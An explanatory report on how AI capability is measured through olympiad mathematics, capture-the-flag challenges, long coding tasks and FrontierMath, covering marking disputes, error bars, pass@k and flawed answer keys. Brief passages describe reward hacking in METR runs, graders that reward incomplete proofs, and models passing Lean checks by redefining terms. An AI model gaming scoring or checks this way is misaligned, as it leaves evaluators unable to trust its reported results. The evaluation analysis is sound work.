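# Measuring AI capability gains on competition mathematics, capture-the-flag and long coding tasks

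## What do these tests measure, and why these three kinds?

AI developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure and compare what AI models can do. Much of the public evidence that AI is improving comes from three kinds of benchmark. Olympiad mathematics benchmarks use problems from contests for gifted school students. Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges come from security competitions, where the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or website and retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. In long coding tasks, the solver must produce working software, and evaluators grade each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

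A score on any of these tests measures only how often a system succeeded at one type of task, under conditions the evaluator chose.

### One task of each kind

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for national teams of up to six students. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants take two exams on consecutive days. Each exam has three problems and a limit of four and a half hours, and each solution earns a whole number of points up to seven.

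Problem 1 of 2026 starts with 2026 whole numbers on a blackboard, all greater than 1. A move takes two numbers m and n that are both greater than 1 and replaces them with their greatest common divisor, gcd(m, n), and with lcm(m, n) / gcd(m, n), where lcm is the least common multiple. If the board held only 4 and 6, the moves would give 2 and 6, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 6, and the game would stop. Contestants had to prove that the game always ends with exactly one number greater than 1, and that this number is the same whichever moves the player makes.

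*IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) gives a proof of a few lines. If m and n share no factor, the move permanently adds a 1 to the board; if they do share one, the product of all the numbers falls. Neither can go on forever, so the game ends. The rest of the proof uses the number of times any given prime p divides each number. A move turns two such counts x and y, with x the smaller, into x and y − x, which leaves their greatest common divisor unchanged. The greatest common divisor of all the counts therefore stays fixed, and at the end it is the count for the surviving number. The hard part is finding this invariant, which a trained reader can then check in a minute or two.

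The CTF example comes from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which gathers 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. In one challenge, the solver gets the address of a website that asks for one-time passwords, along with a copy of the site's source code. The code contains two mistakes. A working username and password are left in a file, and the routine that checks the one-time passwords compares values so loosely that it accepts the wrong type of value. A solver who spots both mistakes and sends the right request receives the flag. The copy contains only a dummy flag, so reading the code is not enough. Submitting the real flag scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

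*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming task that takes a human expert about eight hours. The task is to speed up a Python tool that replays trades against past data, making it about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip, without breaking any of its functions. Kwa and colleagues work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley group whose measurements of long coding tasks often come up in the debate over AI progress.

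### Why evaluators chose tasks like these

In all three cases, people can check the result without much argument. A program can compare a submitted flag with the stored string, and a test program can run the faster trading tool and time it. Olympiad proofs take more work to check because somebody has to read them, but the markers follow a scheme that the contest's jury approved in advance. Some olympiad problems also have a short final answer. Problem 3 of 2026 asks for a formula, and a program could compare a model's formula with the correct one, but that would not show whether the model had proved the formula or guessed it.

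The tasks also come with a human baseline, the measured performance or completion time of people on the same tasks, but "human level" refers to different people for each kind of task. In the olympiad, they are gifted teenagers. About 680 contestants from more than 120 countries and regions took part in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026). For CTF challenges, Zhang and colleagues use the time the fastest team took to solve each challenge in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, mostly from professionals who started each task without prior context, as a new hire would.

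Checkable tasks are also the easiest to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever earned the reward. A developer who can score a task automatically already has most of what this requires. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes, as a general rule, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training are those where everyone agrees on what makes a solution good, and where a checker can judge large numbers of solutions in seconds, with little noise, and rank them from worse to better. Wei notes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet every condition except the ranking, and expects AI to become much stronger at verifiable tasks than at others.

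The history of benchmarks supports this rule less than it seems to. Wei also points out that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so a list of solved benchmarks has hardly any unverifiable tasks for comparison. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* also argues that "hard to verify" isn't a single category. Still, the mechanism gives a good reason to suspect that progress on these tests is ahead of progress elsewhere. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the tests leave out features of real workplaces, where goals shift during a project, the work depends on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. How far the test results carry over to such work is an empirical question.

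### One evaluation run from start to finish

A language model by itself only produces text. To have it repair a program or attack a website, an evaluator connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which works in steps until it finishes or runs out of budget. In the loop that Zhang and colleagues built, the model reads a record of the task so far and writes a command, then the scaffold runs the command on an isolated machine and adds the output to the record. Small design choices matter, such as how much of the record the model can see. Their agent could see the original instructions and only its last three steps.

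According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, pick a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. Trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and settings is called elicitation. The practice tasks are separate from the test tasks, so staff cannot simply tune the setup to fit the test.

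Then the agent makes six independent attempts at each test task, about 1,000 runs in total. Each run has a time limit and a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text.) The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, rather than the theoretical one day, because machines break and tasks turn out to need fixing. Afterwards METR checks whether the token budget was large enough and looks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a task marked as solved by exploiting the scoring. Human reviewers make the final decision on suspicious cases.

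The simplest summary of such a run is the agent's success rate on each task, averaged over the tasks. METR also converts the results into a time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

An average score needs a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model attempts each of n questions once and answers a share s correctly, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a model that solves half of 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, the interval is 50% ± 15.5 percentage points. If two models scored 45% and 55% on such a test, the difference would be weak evidence that one was better.

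Repeated attempts at each task narrow the interval, but only to a limit. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, six attempts per task cut the variance by five ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of tasks still adds variance. For the 40-task example, six attempts bring the margin down to about 10 points and unlimited attempts to about 9. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, the true standard error can be three times the one calculated by treating them as independent. Kwa and colleagues allow for this by recalculating their results on 10,000 random redraws of task families, tasks and attempts. None of these methods detects a bad setup, such as a poor scaffold, which lowers the score without making the interval look less reliable.

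### One attempt or ten

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as solving a task. The usual measures are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If a model solves a task on 30% of independent attempts, its pass@1 is 0.30. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so its pass@10 is about 0.97. Two reports could therefore correctly give the same model 30% and 97% on the same task because they used different measures.

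In practice nobody knows the 30% in advance, and evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard method. Run the task n times, count the successes c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in six runs, there are 20 ways to pick three of the runs, and 4 of those contain no success, so pass@3 comes to 0.80. Putting the observed success rate of one third straight into 1 − (1 − p)^3 would give 0.70, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

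The rise from 30% to 97% applies to a single task, and retrying usually raises the score on a whole benchmark less. Codex, the early code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. If every problem had been equally hard for it, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Some problems were evidently so hard for it that retrying hardly helped. METR reports a similar split for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, its pass@1 would be 50% and its pass@10 only about 67%. A benchmark's pass@k therefore can't be calculated from its average pass@1, or vice versa.

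A high pass@k is also of little use unless someone can tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs per problem with a refined version of Codex. Picking a program that passed the tests solved 77.5% of the problems. Picking the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% from a single attempt. For an attacker looking for a flag, pass@10 is a fair measure of what they could do, because finding the flag shows that the attack worked. But if only one of ten proofs is correct, someone has to read them all to identify it.

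Two reports on the same model can give different scores because they used different settings, such as the number of attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit repeatedly within one attempt and gave credit if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they were not. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points on a sample of 12 research-level mathematics problems, with large differences between models. On one software benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points.

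According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching scaffolds can also change scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Even one company's scores may not be comparable between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic ran one of its models on 489 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and the next generation on all 500 with fewer tools, and later averaged scores over 5 trials, then 25, then 5 again.

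### How a benchmark wears out

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, so the model may be reproducing a memorized solution when it appears to be working one out. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 problems by hand because they had trained Codex on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions, and nearly half of their challenges are newer than the training data of all but one of the models they tested.

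The olympiad is less exposed to contamination because its rules call for new problems that are kept secret until the contest. Huang and Yang (2025) used that year's newly released problems for this reason in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. The protection doesn't last, as Chen's solutions to the 2026 problems are dated 17 July, one day after the second exam paper.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Lee's example is MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge from 2020. When it was released, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model can hardly score higher legitimately. AI companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

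## How is olympiad mathematics marked, and what have AI systems scored?

Some mathematics contests require only a final answer, while others require a proof that someone must check for correctness. AI systems became very good at final answers before they could write reliable proofs, so a high score in "competition mathematics" can reflect either ability.

### Final answers and written proofs

The usual final-answer test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam that strong US students take to qualify for the national olympiad. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as OpenAI researcher Noam Brown notes in a comment reprinted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. A program can mark it instantly, and a random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

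Exams of this kind no longer separate the leading models. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, using newly released problems to avoid contamination. The best models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed the top 1% of human participants. A 15-question exam is too coarse to compare models well at that level, because each wrong answer lowers the score by 6.7 percentage points.

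A right answer is also weak evidence of sound reasoning, since a correct guess earns full credit on the AIME but very little at an olympiad. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested this by giving 11 of the best reasoning models the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and marking their full written solutions. Models with impressive AIME scores had "substantial limitations" when writing rigorous proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that no model did well on the USAMO at first, although its author thought at the time that small improvements would be enough for many of the problems.

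### How the IMO arrives at a mark

Marking is partly a negotiation, which the IMO's regulations call coordination. Each country's team leader and deputy read their own contestants' solutions, and the host's markers, called coordinators, read them independently. Both sides use the jury-approved marking scheme. Evan Chen (2025), who has worked as a coordinator, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the scheme covers the typical kinds of partial progress and how many points each is worth.

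Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy to agree on a score for each solution. If they can't agree, the case goes to the captain in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury of all team leaders. For the host country's contestants, the leaders from the country that proposed the problem replace the host's coordinators.

The exam has six problems worth 7 points each, for a maximum score of 42. Normally no more than half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The medal thresholds depend on that year's scores. Gold required 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so a score of 34 earned silver in 2025 but would have earned gold in either of the other years.

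Contestants with the same total score may have solved different numbers of problems. In the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2026, two silver medalists from the same team have 26 points each, but one wrote three complete solutions, while the other wrote two and earned 5 and 6 points for nearly solving two more.

The 35 points that Google and OpenAI each reported in 2025 are easier to interpret because they required five complete solutions. Neither company's system earned any points on Problem 6, and the other five problems were worth 7 points each. Losing one point would have lowered either result from gold to silver, which became important in the argument over who had marked the proofs.

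### 2024: four problems in up to three days

The first medal-level result avoided most of the difficulty of marking because software checked the proofs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems that worked together. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step. To train it, the company used a language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into formal statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements and trained on each one that passed the check, which helped it solve harder problems. It kept training during the contest, using its own variations of the contest problems. AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a symbolic geometry engine, handled the geometry.

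Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. The four included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. They did not solve either combinatorics problem.

The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems took minutes on one problem and up to three days on others, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions by the IMO's rules, but not through the coordination process.

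Google DeepMind does not say how many proofs its systems tried. For formal proofs, that number affects how much computing the result took more than how credible it is. The checker rejects failed attempts, so nobody has to pick the correct proof from many plausible ones. Systems that write proofs in ordinary language lack this advantage.

### 2025: two systems with 35 points

A year later, two companies reached the gold threshold with models that read the problems and wrote proofs in English. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google's system solved five problems within the 4.5-hour limit and that IMO coordinators marked its solutions. The system explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. Google had trained it further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data.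 It also gave the system a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included general hints on approaching IMO problems in its instructions.

OpenAI organized its own marking. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reprints a statement by the company's Alexander Wei, who reports that an experimental model worked through two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medalists marked each proof independently, and a score became final only when all three agreed. Neither company published how many attempts its system made at each problem.

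Publicly available models did much worse when MathArena ran them on the same exam. *AI for Mathematics* (2025) quotes the project's verdict, "Not Even Bronze". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 31% (about 13 points), and Grok 4 scored 11.9% (5 points). MathArena's judges give credit for written proofs criterion by criterion, according to AIMS's *MathArena*, an entry in a Stanford catalog of benchmarks.

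The same models could do far better with more software around them. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang had a model write a solution, then repeatedly check it for errors and revise it. With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each reached gold level. The change of scaffold therefore raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 20 points, roughly half the scale. Some of that gain may have come from hints in the prompts. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that the prompts in Huang and Yang's first paper suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2.

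Forecasters on prediction markets had thought an AI gold medal unlikely that year. Epoch AI argues that it was only a small step, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* calculated that no IMO exam in the previous 20 years had contained five problems rated so easy. On an exam with two very hard problems, the same systems might have scored 28 points.

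### The dispute over the 2025 marks

OpenAI announced its score shortly after the closing ceremony, and Google announced its own the following Monday. Thang Luong, who led Google's project, argued that a medal claim needs the organizers' official marking guideline, which they do not publish. *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad* quotes Luong as saying that systems that had skipped official marking "might have lost one point and gotten silver." Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* reported this possibility as fact, saying that OpenAI had lost a point. OpenAI's proofs had not gone through official marking, so there was no official deduction.

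OpenAI's best defense was that it had published its proofs. One commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* read both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected them all to earn full marks, even though OpenAI's proof for Problem 4 was very roundabout.

The official marking had critics too. The coordinator who wrote that post described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to judge solutions on the spot. Real coordination uses confidential marking schemes, input from team leaders, and discussion among coordinators to keep marks consistent. *IMO 2025* (2025), by a problem-setter and grader at the contest, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual graders is not an endorsed process.

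However, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google's 35 points and praised the clarity of its proofs. The critics' complaint also matters less for these solutions than for most, because coordination is most important for partial credit, where markers have to decide how many points to deduct for a gap. A complete and correct proof should earn 7 points under any scheme, so official marking adds little support for either score of 35 once competent readers have checked the published proofs.

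Official marking could not show whether the conditions were fair. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Luong and Lockhart include a similar caveat at the end of Google's announcement.

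The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medalist, used an imaginary human team to explain the problem. The team leader gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets them work together, steers them toward promising approaches and submits only the best of their six solutions. If no solution looks good enough, the leader quietly withdraws the team. The students still write every proof, but a team that would otherwise struggle to win bronze might reliably win gold. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest.

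*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies that almost every high school student would still score zero with nearly all of that help. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the systems can do olympiad mathematics, but it does not help with comparisons between models or between years. Conditions matter a lot in those comparisons, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's jump from 13 points to gold level shows. The coordinator's post points out a separate problem, which is that a company can keep a bad result to itself, while contestants have their marks published even if they score zero.

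People also disagreed about when OpenAI should have announced its result. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, wrote that the companies cooperating with the IMO had agreed to wait until 28 July so that attention would stay on the students. Brown replied that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the ceremony. He also said that the IMO had invited OpenAI to a contest in formal language about two months earlier, that OpenAI had declined, and that it had heard nothing about a contest in ordinary language.

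### 2026: full marks

The procedure was clearer in 2026. According to AFP, companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit solutions within a set time. Huawei announced a perfect score of 42 for its system Celia, and the social media company Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, announced the same score for dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42. Xiaohongshu said its score came from the IMO's official judging process and that it had allowed no human intervention. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of three related models and still in beta.

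The best-documented official entry scored lower. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry, a system built from three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, with no formal prover, outside tools or internet access. For each problem, the system wrote 384 proofs using eight different prompts, and models judged every proof. If none passed, the system used the judges' criticisms to write 192 revisions of up to 16 of the best. It could run up to eight rounds in total, producing at most 1,728 proofs per problem.

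Official graders gave the submitted proofs 30 points, one more than gold required. The system earned full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. This is similar to a weak human gold, as one contestant won gold with four complete solutions and one extra point. But the run took about 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to running about 530 high-end chips for the nine hours of the contest. More time helped only modestly. After more than eight hours of searching, the system produced a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave 4 points out of 7.

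| System | Score | Marked by | Time limit | Attempts per problem | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | 28 | Gowers and Myers, by IMO rules | None; took up to three days | Not published | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | 35 | IMO coordinators | 4.5 hours per session | Several in parallel; number not published | Luong and Lockhart |
| OpenAI experimental model (2025) | 35 | Three former medalists, for OpenAI | 4.5 hours per session | Not published | *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* |
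| dots-note-3.0 (2026) | 42 | IMO organizers, according to Xiaohongshu | Set by the organizers | Not reported | AFP |
| Celia (2026) | 42 | Not reported; Huawei announced the score | Set by the organizers | Not reported | AFP |
| Nemotron system (2026) | 30 | Official IMO graders | 4.5 hours per session | Up to 1,728 | Moshkov and colleagues |

Outsiders also tested other models on the 2026 paper. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported on LinkedIn that four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, all scored 42. AFP covered these runs but did not report who marked the proofs.

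*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of the six problems on five models whose training data predated the contest. The developers of AutoFyn, a scaffold, ran each model through its maker's web interface, its maker's coding agent and AutoFyn. A different AI model audited each set of proofs, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits. The marking was harsher than the IMO's in one respect, because a proof missing an essential step scored 0, with no partial credit.

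Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, completed the whole paper both in Anthropic's coding agent and in AutoFyn. The scaffold still made a difference for weaker models. GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points in its maker's agent to 32.0 in AutoFyn, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0. These figures come from AutoFyn's developers, who have an obvious interest in the comparison. Scaffolding also had limits, as none of the 18 runs of models below the frontier, across both agent setups, solved Problem 3.

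Several systems can now solve all six IMO problems, so the exam can still be used to rank weaker models and scaffolds but not the strongest ones. Evaluators have turned to research-level problems such as those in FrontierMath.

### Can a model mark the proofs?

People can mark six solutions a year from each company, but not the hundreds of thousands of proofs that developers generate in training, or every candidate in a search like NVIDIA's. Brown estimated that an expert needs hours to grade one IMO proof. One commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* suspected that this was too high, but even a lower figure would leave too much work for people. Developers therefore use models as graders, and need to know how often those graders agree with people.

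In NVIDIA's entry, two versions of Nemotron each judged every proof eight times during the search. The system accepted a proof only if it received the top score in all 16 judgments. A final panel then scored each finalist 48 times on the IMO's 0-to-7 scale, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average. After the contest, Moshkov and colleagues had a separate jury of models grade the most promising proofs again.

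The search-time model judges and the later model jury both scored the entry at about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The models and the official graders agreed on the four complete solutions. They differed on Problems 3 and 6, where the models gave about 4 points in total and the official graders gave 2.

Six proofs are a very small sample, but it is worrying that the automatic graders recognized the correct proofs and erred only by scoring bad ones too high. Checking with a second jury didn't help, which Moshkov and colleagues take as a sign that the models miss the same errors. The entry cleared the gold threshold by one point and the graders were off by two, so an automatic score this close to the threshold could not have established a medal.

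Larger comparisons use proofs that people have already marked. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tests 20 models as graders on human-marked USAMO 2025 proofs and on a synthetic set, with and without a marking rubric. Smaller graders from the Prometheus family were tested only with the rubric, because they gave no usable scores without it. This makes them hard to use for reproducing IMO marks independently, since the official marking scheme is not available.

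Errors in automatic grading can also affect training. If a developer uses a grader's scores as rewards and the grader accepts incomplete proofs, the model learns to write them. A similar grader can then inflate the model's test score by accepting the same flaws. NVIDIA used GPT-5.5, another company's model, to evaluate its proof-writing model during training. This protects against errors specific to one family of models, but not against errors that different families share.

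## What measures mathematical ability once contest problems are solved?

The olympiad can't measure improvement beyond its maximum score of 42 points. A system that barely solves all six problems gets the same score as one that could solve much harder problems. Evaluators could still compare the systems' time and cost, but that measures efficiency. To measure greater ability, they need harder problems, which are also harder to mark.

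### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath to go well beyond contest level. Expert mathematicians write and vet the problems, nearly all of which are unpublished. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes four tiers of difficulty, with the first three ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level and the fourth at research level.

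FrontierMath is a final-answer test like the AIME, though its answers are much harder to guess. The model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A program then gives the answer one point or none. Each attempt is limited to a million tokens, and a model that reaches 660,000 must submit in its next message.

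Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to a subset. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that OpenAI held nearly all the problems and solutions at the time, while Epoch AI kept back 50 for independent testing. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Outsiders can't check whether it kept that promise, which is a reason for extra caution about OpenAI's own scores.

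When FrontierMath launched in late 2024, the models that Epoch AI tested solved less than 2% of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a starting point for 2025 of 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3 model. The 24% probably came from a different setup, because *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) ranks o3 only fifth in September 2025, when the highest score was GPT-5's 24.8%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%.

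Tier 4 remained difficult for a little longer. Epoch AI had described some of its 50 problems as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades." In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that a system of AI agents had solved 23 of the 48 private ones. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems, so the system's developers never saw them. However, the system had no limit on tokens or model calls, unlike the models in Epoch AI's usual tests.

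The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath was 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but models had passed that by the end of 2025. Forecasters looking only one year ahead did much better, and their median forecast in Epoch AI's comparison, 40% for the end of 2025, was almost exactly right.

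The best model scores 94% on FrontierMath, which leaves the benchmark almost as little room to measure further gains as the olympiad. That model misses at most about 20 of the private problems, and some of those misses may be due to errors in the answer key.

### When the answer key is wrong

The early scores and the 94% aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in between. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a new version, for which it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

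If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution scores zero. With a third of the problems fatally flawed, even a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 67% on the old version, so some of the rise to 94% must come from the corrections. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across models while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Older comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the older percentages. A fair trend would use the scores that Epoch AI has since published for some earlier models on the corrected problems.

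*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could finish in about a day or less. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its parameters so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem requires the solver to find a paper about a black-string model in five-dimensional spacetime, rework its equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically, which took a co-author of that paper about a day.

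GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with web search, answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, at an average cost of about $2.30 each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 answered 46. Each agent ran only once, so a gap of three problems is weak evidence that Astra is better. Without web search, the two tied at 46.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected their solutions, all of these answers turned out to be right.

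This way of correcting the key misses mistakes that the model and the expert share, because reviewers recheck an answer only when a strong model disagrees with it. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. They are probably still rare, since most of the answers are numbers that two people are unlikely to get wrong in the same way by chance. But when models are about as accurate as the people who write the key, the last few points of a score depend on the quality of the key as well as the ability of the model.

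### Checking answers that nobody has

Open problems have no answer key that could contain errors and no complete solution that a model could have memorized. But a person or a program still has to decide whether a proposed solution is correct.

Experts can measure a model's mathematical ability by reading its arguments. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, made by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946, concerns how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians examined the model's argument, and those interviewed in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* said it would have been less convincing if people hadn't cleaned it up.

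The First Proof project organized such reading more like a journal's peer review. Its second round, described by Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their research but never published. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. Referees can judge novelty and clarity as well as correctness, but they must repeat the work for every new system.

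The alternative is to require a proof in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used at the 2024 olympiad. People can trust a proof that Lean accepts without understanding it, but someone still has to understand the formal statement well enough to check that it matches the original problem. If the statement leaves out a condition or changes a definition, Lean can certify a proof of an easier theorem.

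Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a checker called Comparator. It holds a trusted copy of each statement and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, so a model can't pass by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true. Bloom also checked that each statement Epoch AI had automatically translated into Lean matched the original question.

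On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside the paper. People had done almost none of the checking by then. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release so far. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

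Other results in the same release had no Lean proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The Chinese article *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (返朴, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and patched another 14. A simple count of the results would therefore have mixed machine-checked theorems with drafts.

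On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP less than four hours apart. Leslie Valiant made this conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in 1979. It concerns how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. For a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a larger square can be computed quickly, even though its full formula is enormous. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

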